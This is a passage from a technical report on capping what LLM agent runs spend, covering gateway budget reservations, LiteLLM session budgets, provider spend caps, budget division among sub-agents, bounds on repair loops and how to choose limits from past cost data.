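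An output cap, often named `max_tokens` in the request, limits this unknown length. The provider stops the model when its output reaches the cap. Suppose a call has 200,000 input tokens and a cap of 13,000 output tokens. At the earlier prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, the input costs at most $0.60 and the output at most about $0.20, so c is about $0.80. If the provider has cached nearly all the input at a tenth of the price and the model writes 1,000 tokens, the same call costs about $0.09.

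When a request has no cap on output tokens, LiteLLM uses the limit configured for the model. For a model that can write 64,000 tokens, the output alone would require a reservation of $0.96. A low cap reduces the reservation but may cut an answer off before it is finished. If the model was partway through a tool call, the fragment may be useless, and a second attempt has to be paid for.

The estimate must also use the highest price that could apply. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, has a higher rate for prompts above a certain length, and a gateway that used only the lower rate would reserve too little for long prompts.

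No useful maximum cost is available for some work. LiteLLM can't reserve money for routes without token prices, including those for some image and audio requests, so it relies on recorded spending for them. Batch jobs, which submit many prompts at once for later processing, are even harder to limit because the request contains only a reference to a file, and LiteLLM can't price the prompts inside it. LiteLLM releases the reservation once the provider accepts the job and records the cost when the job finishes, after the money has been spent.

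### How far spending can exceed the limit

Let B be the spending limit, N the largest number of calls in progress at once, and c the most that one call can cost. Suppose the gateway records each call's cost only after the call ends, and refuses new calls once recorded spending reaches B.

Consider the last call that the gateway admits. At that moment, recorded spending is still below B. At most N calls are in progress, including the new one, and each can add at most c. Total spending can therefore approach, but not exceed,

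B + N·c.

With a limit of $50 and 20 parallel calls at up to $0.80 each, the run can spend up to $66, which is 32% over the limit. With 100 parallel calls, it can spend up to $130. A single agent that makes one call at a time can exceed the limit by only $0.80, so simple bookkeeping is enough.

Reservation removes the term that grows with N. The gateway admits a call only if spent + reserved + c is at most B. When the call settles, its actual cost replaces c. If c is a true maximum, this can't raise the sum, so the run stays within B however many calls are in progress.

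A gateway can also reserve a smaller amount, r, for each call. Each of the N calls in progress can then exceed its reservation by up to c − r, so the bound becomes B + N·(c − r). The table applies this bound to the $50 limit.

| Reserved per call | Highest possible spending | Money held while 20 calls run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $66 | $0 |
| $0.50 | $56 | $10 |
| $0.80 (the true maximum) | $50 | $16 |

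The guarantee ties up money, as the last column shows. Suppose the calls cost $0.20 each on average. The run spends $4 of the $16 held for 20 calls and gets $12 back, but no other call can use that $12 while the 20 calls are running. If the run has already spent $34 when they start, the gateway refuses a twenty-first. If the agent's program treats that refusal as final, the run ends at about $38 with $12 unspent, which is a false trip.

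The gateway can avoid this by making a call wait when only other calls' reservations block it, and tripping when the money already spent leaves too little for another call. The run slows as it approaches its limit. With $8 left, it can make ten such calls at once, and with $0.80 left, only one. When too little is left for a full-size call, the gateway can lower the output cap to what the remaining money will buy. With $0.65 left, the call in the example could still write about 3,300 tokens.

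Reserving a typical cost instead of the maximum leaves less money idle but weakens the limit. LiteLLM recommends reserving near the 95th percentile of a model's past output for its limits on tokens per minute. This is sensible for a rate limit because a brief excess does little harm, but if a spending limit used the same estimate, about one call in twenty would cost more than the gateway had reserved for it.

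Anthropic's gateway for Claude apps checks a developer's past spending before each request and adds the new cost after the response, without reserving any budget in advance. The formula with N·c therefore applies to a developer who runs many agents in parallel. Anthropic describes the amounts as estimates that serve as "a circuit breaker rather than an invoice". That seems reasonable for caps of hundreds of dollars a month, where a few extra calls hardly matter.

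### AWS's advice: limits per cycle, task and day

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, part of its design guidance for agent systems, advises customers to place cost controls outside the agent's control loop and to check the budget before each invocation. It recommends three budgets that apply together:

- a limit per cycle of the agent's loop, to catch an individual runaway loop;
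- a limit per task, to catch the combined work behind one user request;
- a limit per day, to catch high use that continues across many tasks.

Each limit catches overspending that the others would miss or catch later. Suppose a company allows $2 per cycle, $50 per task and $400 per day. A cycle that launches hundreds of paid searches hits the $2 limit long before it would reach the task limit. Ordinary tasks that cost $45 each never reach the cycle or task limit, but the daily limit stops the ninth one partway.

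The gateway compares the pseudocode's c with the room left in each of the three budgets and reserves it in all three in one atomic step. If it reserved them one after another, a refusal at the daily level could leave money reserved in the task's budget for a call that was never made.

AWS recommends a separate cap on the number of tool calls because each call incurs both the tool's own fee and the cost of the tokens the model needs to read the result. It also suggests slowing agents down as a budget runs low.

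The guidance points customers to AWS's own products, mainly policies in its AgentCore Gateway, and gives no test results. Customers also have to check what kind of limit a product enforces. For example, the limits in AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* cover tokens per minute and concurrent connections, but they don't cap total use. At $3 per million input tokens, an agent limited to 100,000 input tokens a minute can spend up to $0.30 a minute on them, or $432 every day it keeps running.

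### LiteLLM's session budgets

Many gateways set budgets per API key or team. In a post on its TokenOps cost-control system, Microsoft argues that such a gateway can't identify which calls belong to the same run, especially when the run uses several keys or processes. Attaching a run identifier to every call solves this problem.

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes how LiteLLM meters calls by session, its term for a run. The calling program marks each call with a trace identifier in the header `x-litellm-trace-id`. An administrator can set a budget per session, such as $5, and a maximum number of calls. After each successful call, LiteLLM adds the cost to the session's total. It checks that total before each new call and refuses the call if the total exceeds the budget.

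LiteLLM records a session's spending after each call, so the session can exceed its budget. Its sample error message shows a session that has spent $5.0032 of $5.00. The documentation doesn't specify whether LiteLLM's reservations also cover session budgets. If they don't, a session that has spent almost all of a $5 budget could start 20 parallel calls at up to $0.80 each and bring its total to almost $21.

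The caller supplies the trace identifier, so a program that generates a new one for each retry would start a new $5 total each time. An administrator can make LiteLLM reject calls without an identifier, but that would not prevent this. The identifier should therefore come from whatever starts the run, such as a job scheduler, and every agent in the run should pass it on unchanged.

A firmer solution is to issue a separate key for each run, because an agent can invent a new identifier but not a valid key. A LiteLLM key can have its own budget, which never resets unless the administrator sets a reset period.

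#### What the one-hour expiry means for long runs

LiteLLM deletes a session's total after one hour by default. A run that finishes in ten minutes is unaffected. Whether a longer run loses its total partway through depends on when the hour starts, which the documentation doesn't specify.

If the hour starts with the first call, the session gets a new $5 budget every hour. A ten-hour run could spend about $50, and an eleven-day loop like the one in the GetOnStack story could spend about $1,320. If the hour restarts with each successful call, the spending total resets only after an hour without one, for instance while the run waits for a slow tool or waits overnight for a person to respond.

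The expiry also affects runs that LiteLLM has already stopped. Once a session exceeds its budget, LiteLLM refuses further calls, so nothing adds to the total. Unless refused calls also restart the hour, the total expires within an hour of the last successful call, and an agent that is still retrying then gets another $5 without anyone's approval.

Administrators can set the expiry in seconds. It should be longer than the longest run, including any time spent waiting for a person. To find out when the expiry period starts, a developer can set it to 60 seconds, make a cheap call every 40 seconds and check whether the total survives the first minute. To test whether the breaker closes by itself, the developer can use up the budget, wait until the expiry has passed and see whether another call succeeds.

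### What the agent receives when a call is refused

Once a session exceeds its budget, LiteLLM refuses further calls with error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests". Programs often respond to a 429 by waiting and trying again, which helps when traffic is briefly too heavy but not when the budget has run out. The provider doesn't charge for the refused attempts, but a program that keeps retrying will start spending again as soon as someone raises the limit or the budget resets.

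Providers signal spending refusals in different ways. OpenAI's *Spend limits* lists separate error codes for an organisation's limit and a project's limit, both under 429. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that a 429 for a monthly spending cap lacks the header giving the wait time, and that automatic retries, including those in Anthropic's own SDK, fail until access resumes. When usage reaches a limit set by the customer, Anthropic normally returns a 400 error instead. Its gateway for Claude apps adds a header with an instruction not to retry.

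An agent's program therefore has to read the reason for a refusal as well as the status code. If the reason is the budget, the program should save its work and end or pause the run.

### Account limits at the model providers

An account limit's usefulness as a backstop to the gateway depends on whether it stops calls or only sends a warning, and on how quickly it reacts. The table summarises documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and the AWS Budgets guide.

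| Control | Scope | At the limit | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend limit | Organisation or project, monthly | Alert, or refusal if the customer turns on the hard limit | "Not instantaneous", no figure |
| Anthropic spend limit | Organisation or workspace, monthly | Refusal | No figure |
| Google spend cap in AI Studio | Project, monthly | Blocks Gemini API use | About 10 minutes |
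| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, monthly | Refuses new requests, finishes those in progress | Not instantaneous; final costs usually appear within a day |
| AWS Budgets | Chosen by the customer | Alert, with an optional automatic action | Up to three updates a day, typically 8–12 hours apart |

The cost of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate of spending. If the sixteen workers in the first section's table took an hour to spend their $130, a ten-minute delay would cost about $22. At the rate Mandiant's accounting agent spent, an eight-hour delay would cost more than $400,000 if nothing else intervened. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who deleted all the API keys and still saw charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes. This is a single unverified report, but at that rate Google's delay would cost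 about $100. Google bills the customer for charges that accrue during the delay.

Google Cloud enforces its caps on estimated costs because final costs take too long. The estimates use list prices and exclude discounts, so a customer with a large discount hits the cap early. Google Cloud also advises setting the cap slightly below the true limit. After someone manually lifts a triggered cap, it doesn't trigger again that month unless the customer raises the amount. Lifting the cap to let one job finish may therefore leave every other job in the project uncapped.

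AWS Budgets mainly sends warnings, but customers can attach an action to a budget, such as a policy that stops an account from creating more resources. An action can also shut down a server, but AWS notes that if the server belongs to a group that AWS automatically keeps at a fixed size, the group restarts or replaces it. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* places account budgets with basic alerts at only level two of a five-level maturity scale, and enforced limits per cycle, task and day at level three.

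Account limits are usually far too high to contain a single run. Anthropic's standard tiers have monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and a customer can set a lower figure. But even a well-chosen monthly limit of $10,000 lets one faulty run spend it all on the first day. A limit may also miss some agents. Anthropic says a limit on an organisation's default workspace might not count or stop sessions of its Managed Agents product, although the organisation-wide limit does both.

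Customers also can't assume that a provider's hard limit will stay hard. In May 2024, OpenAI described its new project limits as rejecting any requests over the limit (Willison, 2024). *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains what appears to be a later version of the description, in which requests continue and the budget only triggers alerts. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on July 22. Baker writes for Torii, a company that helps businesses track software spending and has an interest in making providers' own limits look unreliable, but the two descriptions support the claim that the feature changed. Customers who rely on such a limit should test it periodically with a small budget on a spare project.

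### What the meter can miss

A gateway's arithmetic can be perfect and its total still wrong, because it counts only what it can identify and price.

A gateway miscounts spending when its price list is out of date. If a provider doubles its price and the list stays the same, a $50 limit allows $100 of real spending. Reservations don't prevent this because they use the same list. When a model is missing from the list, Anthropic's gateway charges it at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens and logs a warning, so that no model is free. LiteLLM skips budget checks for a model whose prices an administrator has set to zero. This is useful for a model that the company runs on its own machines, but a paid model set to zero by mistake would have no budget limit.

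A model gateway may not count what an agent spends on paid tools. When an agent buys a search, the gateway counts the tokens the model uses to read the results, but not the search company's fee. Such purchases are becoming easier for agents to make. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) introduced a service that lets an agent pay for online resources from a digital wallet, with a spending limit for each session. AWS made the service generally available in August, and *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) says that AWS enforces payment limits in its infrastructure, not in the agent. The session limit covers only purchases from the wallet, so a run with $50 for models and $20 in its wallet can spend $70 unless the company running the agent counts both toward one limit.

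Calls made with a forgotten provider key bypass the gateway, so its total omits them. Comparing that total with the provider's usage report each day can reveal both forgotten keys and stale prices. This helps correct the meter, but it comes too late to stop the run that exposed the fault.

If a gateway crashes after reserving money for a call but before settling it, the money stays reserved and the run has less to spend than it should. LiteLLM documents unexpected refusals from this cause. As a temporary fix, it lets administrators turn reservation off, but warns that parallel calls can then exceed the budget. A safer fix would be to give each reservation an expiry time longer than any call can last, and to count expired reservations as spent until the provider's report shows otherwise.

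### When the meter itself breaks

Sometimes the gateway reads wrong totals or has none to read. LiteLLM's *v1.84.4* release notes describe a fault in the job that resets budgets at the start of each period. The job silently failed for keys created in the web interface, which froze recorded spending and briefly let calls bypass the budget. When LiteLLM runs without a database, it has no total to compare against its overall budget, so it skips the check and keeps serving requests past the limit, with only a single warning at startup.

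When a gateway can't check the budget, it can either allow calls (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). Anthropic's gateway fails open by default if its database doesn't respond within two seconds. Anthropic explains that failing open prevents a database outage from stopping all work with the models, while failing closed guarantees that no spending goes unmetered. Administrators can set the gateway to fail closed instead.

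By default, LiteLLM reads spending from Redis, a fast database that all copies of the gateway share. If Redis restarts from an old snapshot, the total can be too low, and a key can exceed its budget until LiteLLM corrects the figure. LiteLLM cross-checks for this, but recommends a fail-closed setting when a budget must be a strict limit. With that setting, it verifies spending against the main database and refuses the call if neither source is available.

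Whether a breaker should fail open or closed depends on whether someone is watching the run. A developer at a keyboard will notice both an outage and a runaway agent, so failing open adds little risk. For unattended runs, such as those left overnight, the breaker should fail closed, because failing open gives no protection if an agent loops during an outage. The loop may even cause the outage, since a runaway system that floods the gateway with calls may overload its database.

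For work that can't tolerate a sudden stop, a company could allow a small emergency budget. Each copy of the gateway might let a run spend $2 while the shared total is unreachable, track that spending in its own memory and add it to the total later. With five copies, the run could exceed its limit by at most $10 during an outage, provided each copy reserves the maximum cost of every call and doesn't restart before the outage ends.

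## Dividing one budget among many agents

A $50 limit on each agent doesn't cap a run's total spending if agents can start other agents, because each new agent gets its own $50. If an orchestrator starts sixteen workers and each of them starts sixteen more, the run has 273 agents and can spend $13,650 without any agent exceeding its limit.

Limiting the depth of delegation is not enough either, because it doesn't limit the number of agents. With two levels below the orchestrator, a system could have the 273 agents above, or 10,101 if each agent starts a hundred. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for multi-agent systems, sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including one on delegation depth and one on compute cost, and allows them only to decrease from one agent to the next.

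A budget passed from a parent agent to its sub-agents has a similar weakness if no program keeps a running balance. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, a signed credential can authorise a sub-agent to spend up to 50 cents. The program that verifies the credential doesn't track cumulative spending, so ten sub-agents can each hold a valid 50-cent authorisation from a parent that has only 50 cents. The protocol leaves enforcement of the combined limit to the software that runs the agents.

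### The conservation rule

Ye and Tan propose a conservation rule: the budgets that a parent gives its children must sum to no more than the parent's own budget, or

ΣR_i ≤ R_parent.

The rule applies again whenever a child starts children of its own, so new agents divide the existing money instead of adding to it.

The parent's budget also has to cover its own calls. An orchestrator that gives all of its $50 to workers and then pays for a summary has overspent. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) therefore uses a stricter condition, in which a parent's direct costs plus its children's budgets must fit within the parent's budget. The proof starts with agents that have no children, which stay within their budgets because the software stops them at the limit. If all of an agent's children stay within their budgets,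 the condition ensures that the agent and its children together spend no more than the agent's budget. Repeating this step up to the orchestrator covers the whole run. Retries don't weaken the result, because they draw on the same budgets.

Conservation also limits how many agents a run can fund at once. If one call can cost up to $0.80, a $50 budget can fund one call each for at most 62 agents. Sixteen workers with equal shares get about $3.12 each. If each worker divides its share among sixteen more, each sub-worker gets less than $0.20, which is too little for one such call.

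The orchestrator can propose how to divide the budget, but the gateway should check the total and track the balances. Otherwise, the limit is enforced only inside the agents. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, accepts a new sub-agent only if its limits fit within the parent's remaining budget, and it also deducts the sub-agent's spending from the parent's budget.

### Dividing $50 among three agents

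Ye and Tan describe three ways to set each agent's share of the budget. They typically reserve 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. For example, a run might have a $50 budget, with $5 of it held in reserve, and three agents: a researcher, an analyser and a writer.

| Method | Researcher | Analyser | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, when the difficulty of each part is unknown | $15 | $15 | $15 |
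| Proportional to estimated difficulty, here 5:3:1 | $25 | $15 | $5 |
| Negotiated: requests of $30, $15 and $10, with a cap of $20 | $20 | $15 | $10 |

When an agent finishes, its unused money returns to a common pool. Under the proportional split, a researcher that finishes after spending $16 returns $9, which raises the pool from $5 to $14. If the orchestrator then spends $3 on its own calls and grants the analyser another $6, the pool falls to $5.

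Ye and Tan's formula for the pool adds the reserve to the unused money of agents that have finished. At this point it would still give $14, because the orchestrator and the analyser have not finished. A program that follows the formula literally could therefore grant the same $9 twice, so it should subtract each payment and each grant as soon as it is made.

When a child finishes, only the money it did not spend should return to the pool. If the parent recovered the full amount each time, a parent with $10 could fund one $10 child after another indefinitely. In *L3M* (2026), software for running trees of agents, a parent lends budget to its children and gets the loan back when they retire. The proof that spending stays within budget covers one batch of loans at a time, so the proof alone doesn't rule out overspending across successive batches.

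Language models are not especially good at dividing a budget. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) compared two methods. In one, a model divided the budget directly. In the other, the model only estimated how much each phase of the work would gain from more money, and an algorithm then shifted money between phases until another dollar would help each about equally. On 150 coding tasks, with a budget of half what the system would spend without a limit, the algorithm's split kept 94.4% of the unrestricted quality and the model's own split kept 88.1%. The best split also depended on the work. The algorithm gave a refinement phase most of the money in the coding tasks, but divided it almost equally on a set of factual questions.

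*R^3-Bench* (2026) found a related weakness when a single model divided one budget among six problems. When money was very tight, most models failed most often by spending the budget on other problems and leaving too little for ones they could have solved. Many also kept to their original plan after tool results gave them reason to change it. An orchestrator that negotiates budget shares with other agents has to make the same kind of judgement, although funding agents is not quite the same as dividing work among problems.

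### Two tests of Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan tested their framework on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote Python code, and another ran tests and either approved the code or requested a revision. The agents attempted each problem once in a governed run and once in an ungoverned run. Governed runs had a limit of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds, and prompts that reported the budget and what remained of it. Ungoverned runs had no token limit or budget prompts, and up to six rounds.

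| | Ungoverned | Governed |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per run | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls per run | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Governed runs used 90% fewer tokens, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token cap, because the prompts and the number of rounds also changed. The reported figures imply that the cap never stopped a governed run. The variance of 10.1 million corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens. None of 70 values can be more than about 8.2 standard deviations from their average, so no governed run can have used more than about 30,000 tokens.

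The saving came from making half as many calls and using about a fifth as many tokens in each. A cap that never trips can't cause either reduction. Running fewer rounds reduces the number of calls and shortens the record that the agents reread, and the budget prompts may have made the answers shorter.

The runs solved 42 problems without governance and 37 with it (p = 0.13). If governance had no effect on success, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time. Working back from the p-value, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2, so it doesn't show that the governed runs were equally good.

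The second experiment tested the conservation rule in 50 research runs, each with a researcher, an analyser and a reporter whose budgets could total at most 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule, yet one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

Both can be true because the rule applied to the budgets that the orchestrator handed out, which summed to no more than 100,000 tokens, while the 56,000 tokens were actual use. Total use may also have stayed below 100,000 if the other two agents used less than 44,000 between them, but Ye and Tan do not give that total. Perfect compliance mainly confirms that the program can add up the shares before it grants them. That check is necessary, but it does not show whether agents stay within their shares.

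The monitor checked token use only between actions. If it checked after every action, the last action must have used more than 16,000 tokens. Reservations would have prevented this overshoot. Before each call, a gateway should check the run's total as well as the agent's share, so that a mistake in one agent's account cannot push the whole run over its limit.

### When a refund comes too early

Money can also be spent twice when a system returns it to the pool before the outcome of a call is certain. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget for two payments, divided equally between workers A and B:

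1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the network loses the reply.
3. The controlling program stops waiting, treats A as dead and returns A's money to the parent.
4. B receives that money and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments from a budget that covered only two, although each allocation looked correct at the time. The same overspending can happen when an orchestrator cancels a slow worker to recover its budget while the provider is still processing the worker's last call.

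Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money reserved until the gateway has reliable evidence of what happened. If the payment succeeded, the gateway charges for it. If the gateway can prove that the payment did not and cannot happen, it returns the money. If it can never find out, it writes the money off. The reservation never expires with time alone. This loses some of the budget but prevents a late payment from pushing spending over it.

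An agent can have more than one parent. Suppose two workers pass their results to the same reviewer agent, along with access to the same $5. The reviewer has $5 to spend, but a program that adds the two grants together would give it $10. The gateway needs to track where each grant came from, because the tree of budgets doesn't always match the flow of work.

Zhu and Wang prove these properties for a system in which every paid action passes through a trusted gateway. They also checked small cases exhaustively and deliberately crashed test programs at points where a failure would be hard to handle. Their preprint supports the accounting method, but it doesn't show how often these faults occur because it includes no tests with hosted models or in production.

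### Agents that send work back to each other

A company may also want to know before a run how many attempts the agents could make. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a limit on this number for a fixed set of agents that pass work from one to the next. Each agent v may make up to m_v attempts at its part. If it uses them all, a repair can send the work back to an earlier agent. That agent and every agent that depends on it then start again with their full number of attempts.

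If the whole run allows R rounds of repair, the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1)·Σm_v.

With three agents, ten attempts each and R = 2, the agents can make 30 attempts before any repair and 30 more after each of the two repairs, or 90 in total. If the gateway caps each attempt at $0.50, the run can cost at most $45. This bound is often higher than a run can reach. For example, if both repairs return the work only as far back as the second agent, the first agent never restarts, and the run can make at most 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 attempts.

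A repair restores attempts that agents have already used, so the proof tracks two numbers, the repairs left for the whole run and the attempts left in the current round. Each attempt reduces the second number. A repair may raise it, but always reduces the first number, which never goes back up. Once no repairs are left, the agents can only use up their remaining attempts, and then the run stops.

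This argument fails if each agent has its own repair budget and a repair restores that budget as well as the number of attempts. Suppose agents P and Q can each order two repairs, and each sends failed work to the other.

| Event | P's repairs left | Q's repairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| P fails and sends the work to Q, which restarts | 1 | 2 |
| Q fails and sends the work to P, which restarts | 2 | 1 |
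| P fails and sends the work to Q, which restarts | 1 | 2 |

The last row repeats the second, so the two agents can continue forever without either using up its budget. This happens because the counters reset. If they never reset, P and Q would stop after at most four repairs. A single counter for the whole run, which repairs don't reset, stops them after two.

The repair count, like a spending total, has to persist through a crash. If a restart reset it to zero, the example run could make up to 60 more attempts each time it crashed in its last round. Bhardwaj and colleagues' program therefore counts repairs from a saved log. When they tested a counter held in memory instead, the run never ended.

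The theorem assumes that every attempt ends. In the paper's harness, this depended on a time limit that the program did not enforce at first. The theorem also requires the list of agents before the run starts. If agents can create others during the run, the company first has to cap how many they can create and how many attempts each new agent gets. A run that is guaranteed to stop may still produce nothing useful. In one of the paper's tests, an agent process returned only empty output, and the loop used all its attempts and halted, as the theorem predicted.

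Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that the best number of feedback rounds depends on the task and that designers cannot set it in advance. In their design, a tester agent returns work to a solver as often as it judges necessary. This is a good argument against giving every task the same number of rounds, but designers can still set a maximum that applies only if the agents don't stop earlier. Their systems performed best with five agents and three possible loops, and worse with seven agents and five loops, partly because of timeouts.

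### Shared pools and fixed shares

The agents in a run can draw on one shared budget or each receive a fixed share. Khan compared these approaches using three agents that started at the same time. Each agent had one call to make, which required a reservation of 31 units and used 23.

| Arrangement | Total budget | Agents that could make their call | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool, without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
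| Shared pool, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Fixed shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The unlocked pool overspent in all 30 repetitions because all three agents checked the balance before any of them recorded its spending. The repetitions were nearly identical by design, so they show how this overspending happens but don't measure how often it occurs. Khan found 11 reports involving this kind of delegation fault in six agent projects.

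With 60 units, fixed shares stopped all the work even though the total could have paid for two calls. The locked pool allowed only one call because a second reservation did not fit. The first call left 37 units when it finished, enough for a second call if the other agents had waited instead of giving up. Fixed shares need a larger budget to do the same work because an agent that runs out can't use money left in another share.

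A shared pool keeps money from sitting unused in one agent's share, but it lets one agent spend what the others need. A research agent stuck in a loop can spend $47 of a $50 pool, leaving the writing agent $3 to turn the results into a report. If each agent had a fixed share of $25, the research agent would have to stop at $25, and the writing agent would still have its full $25.

Fixed shares also keep working when parts of the system lose contact. Suppose two copies of a gateway can't reach each other and the pool has enough money for one more call. Neither copy can tell whether the other has spent the money, so each must refuse the call or risk spending the same money twice. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this choice for money not allocated in advance. A copy that already holds the money as its own share can safely spend it without asking the other.

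A company can combine the two arrangements. With $50 and three agents, it could guarantee each agent $10, put the other $20 in a shared pool and cap any one agent at $25. A runaway researcher could then take at most $15 from the pool, leaving the analyser and the writer their guaranteed $10 each and another $5 to share. The writer's guarantee matters most because the writer works last, and if it runs out of money, the earlier spending may be wasted.

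A shared pool makes it harder to trace the cause of a trip, because the agent whose call the gateway refuses may not be the one that spent the money. If the researcher spends $49.50 and the writer then requests a call that could cost $0.80, the error appears in the writer's log. The gateway should therefore record which agent made each call and which parent started that agent. Adding up costs by branch of the tree can also reveal a worker that spent little itself but started fifty sub-agents that together used most of the budget.

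## Where to set the limit, and what happens when it is reached

A limit that is too low stops useful work, and one that is too high lets a runaway agent waste more money before it stops. A breaker can ease this trade-off by measuring signs of trouble other than total cost, and by responding to doubtful cases with something milder than a full stop.

### Signals that can trip a breaker

| Signal | What it misses | What it may stop by mistake |
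|---|---|---|
| Total spend | Waste below the limit | Long tasks that are expensive for good reason |
| Spend per hour | Slow loops | A run that starts many workers at once |
| Repeated calls | Loops in which each call differs slightly | An agent that keeps checking whether a long job has finished |
| Lack of progress | Pointless changes that look like progress | An agent that reads for a long time before it writes anything |

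Only a limit on total spending caps what a run can cost, but the other signals can stop a runaway agent sooner. A limit of $100 an hour would have stopped Mandiant's accounting agent within about seven seconds. The same limit would probably never have stopped the Semafor editor's coding agent, which spent only about $4 an hour on its busy days.

Counting repeated calls can catch a loop before it costs much. Carbowitz and Kumar (2026), in *SPOQ*, a preprint on coordinating coding agents, report that one agent tried more than 100 times to install a software package because it did not recognise that the package was already installed. The agent used about $15 in tokens before they detected the loop. They estimate that a typical thirteen-task project costs roughly $28, so even with the extra $15, a $50 project limit would probably not have tripped. Their system now allows three retries of an installation,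 and it halts and asks a person once an agent has issued the same command five times. At the average cost per command, five attempts would have cost less than a dollar.

A plain count of identical calls can also stop normal work. A coding agent may run the same test command after every edit and get different results. TokenOps, Microsoft's cost-control system, therefore checks whether both the action and the result repeat. An agent that rewords its search slightly each time still gets past this check.

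Measuring progress can catch some of those loops. Bhardwaj and colleagues stop an agent after a set number of attempts without progress, and prove that it then makes at most

min{m, w + j*}

attempts. Here m is the maximum number of attempts, w is the number of attempts in a row without progress that triggers a stop, and j* is the last attempt that made progress (0 if none did). With m = 10 and w = 3, an agent that never makes progress stops after three attempts. If its last progress came at attempt 4, it stops after seven.

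They tested the rule with a scripted worker that repaired some records and then stalled. In all four cases the number of attempts matched the formula exactly, and the rule avoided between three and seven of the ten attempts. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per attempt, so seven attempts would take nearly six minutes. The test confirms that the counter works, but it doesn't measure how often real agents stall or how often they would have recovered on the next attempt.

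The rule also depends on what counts as progress. The harness checks whether the agent has changed its files, so an agent that keeps rewriting one paragraph would never trigger the rule. If a task has tests, the number that still fail is a better measure. For tasks that are harder to measure, a second language model could judge progress, but that also costs money. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton says that several customers spent more on agents that observe other agents, and on storing the data, than on the original application.

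### Setting the total from past runs

Agent costs can have a long tail, in which most runs are cheap and a few legitimate ones cost many times as much. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 legitimate runs of one kind of research task. Half cost less than $4, but 5% cost more than $20, 2% more than $35 and 1% more than $50. The most expensive cost $140. The table shows how each of these figures would work as a limit on the next 10,000 runs, assuming ten are runaways and the breaker has no overshoot.

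| Limit | Normal runs stopped | Most that the ten runaways can spend |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | About 500 | $200 |
| $35 | About 200 | $350 |
| $50 | About 100 | $500 |
| $140 | About 10 | $1,400 |

Raising the limit from $20 to $50 risks at most $300 more on runaways and avoids stopping about 400 normal runs, so a fairly generous total limit costs little when runaways are rare.

A multiple of the average cost is a poor way to set the limit. Long tails often resemble a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a run costs more than x is proportional to 1/x^α. α describes how quickly expensive runs become rare. It is 1 if half of the runs that reach $20 go on to exceed $40, and 2 if only a quarter do. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools that attack computer systems to find their weaknesses, applies this model to running times. When α is 1 or less, the expected running time of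 a tool without a cap is infinite, and the average of past runs keeps jumping upward as new extreme runs arrive, so a limit of three times the average never settles.

The most expensive past run is also an unreliable guide. When Bhardwaj and colleagues timed real agents in two sets of runs, three quarters of the turns finished within 72.5 seconds both times, but the slowest turn went from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds. They based their time limits on the stable 72.5-second figure, rounded up to 90 seconds per attempt. A limit based on the slowest turn could never have taken effect before the cap on attempts did. But high percentiles need plenty of data. With only 100 past runs, the threshold for the most expensive 1% depends on just one or two of them.

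The company also needs to remove known runaways from the records but keep runs that an earlier limit cut off, counting them as costing at least that limit. If it leaves out the cut-off runs, each recalculation lowers the limit, which cuts off more runs and lowers the next limit further.

A single limit for all kinds of work would be too loose for cheap tasks. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) proposes a separate cost target for each type of task, set so that 95% of transactions stay below it. The system forecasts the final cost from the type of task, its current stage and the spending so far, and intervenes when the chance of exceeding the target passes a threshold. In a simulation of 20,000 business transactions, the system reduced the 99th-percentile cost by up to 61%, with a false-pause rate of 2–4%. Acharya chose the simulation's parameters and used no field data, so real error rates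 could be quite different.

Past costs show whether a run is unusual, but not whether it is worth finishing. *Agentic Security* gives a formula for the second question. If costs follow a Pareto tail, a finished task is worth v and each minute costs c, the best cap in minutes is

αv / c.

For a cap in dollars, c is 1 and the formula becomes αv. A run that has cost x dollars has roughly an α/x chance of finishing within the next dollar, so continuing is worthwhile as long as αv/x is more than $1. Suppose the result is worth $50 and α is 1. After $40, the next dollar buys a 1-in-40 chance of $50, which is worth $1.25. After $60, it buys a chance worth only $0.83. The run should stop at $50, where the chance is worth exactly the dollar spent on it.

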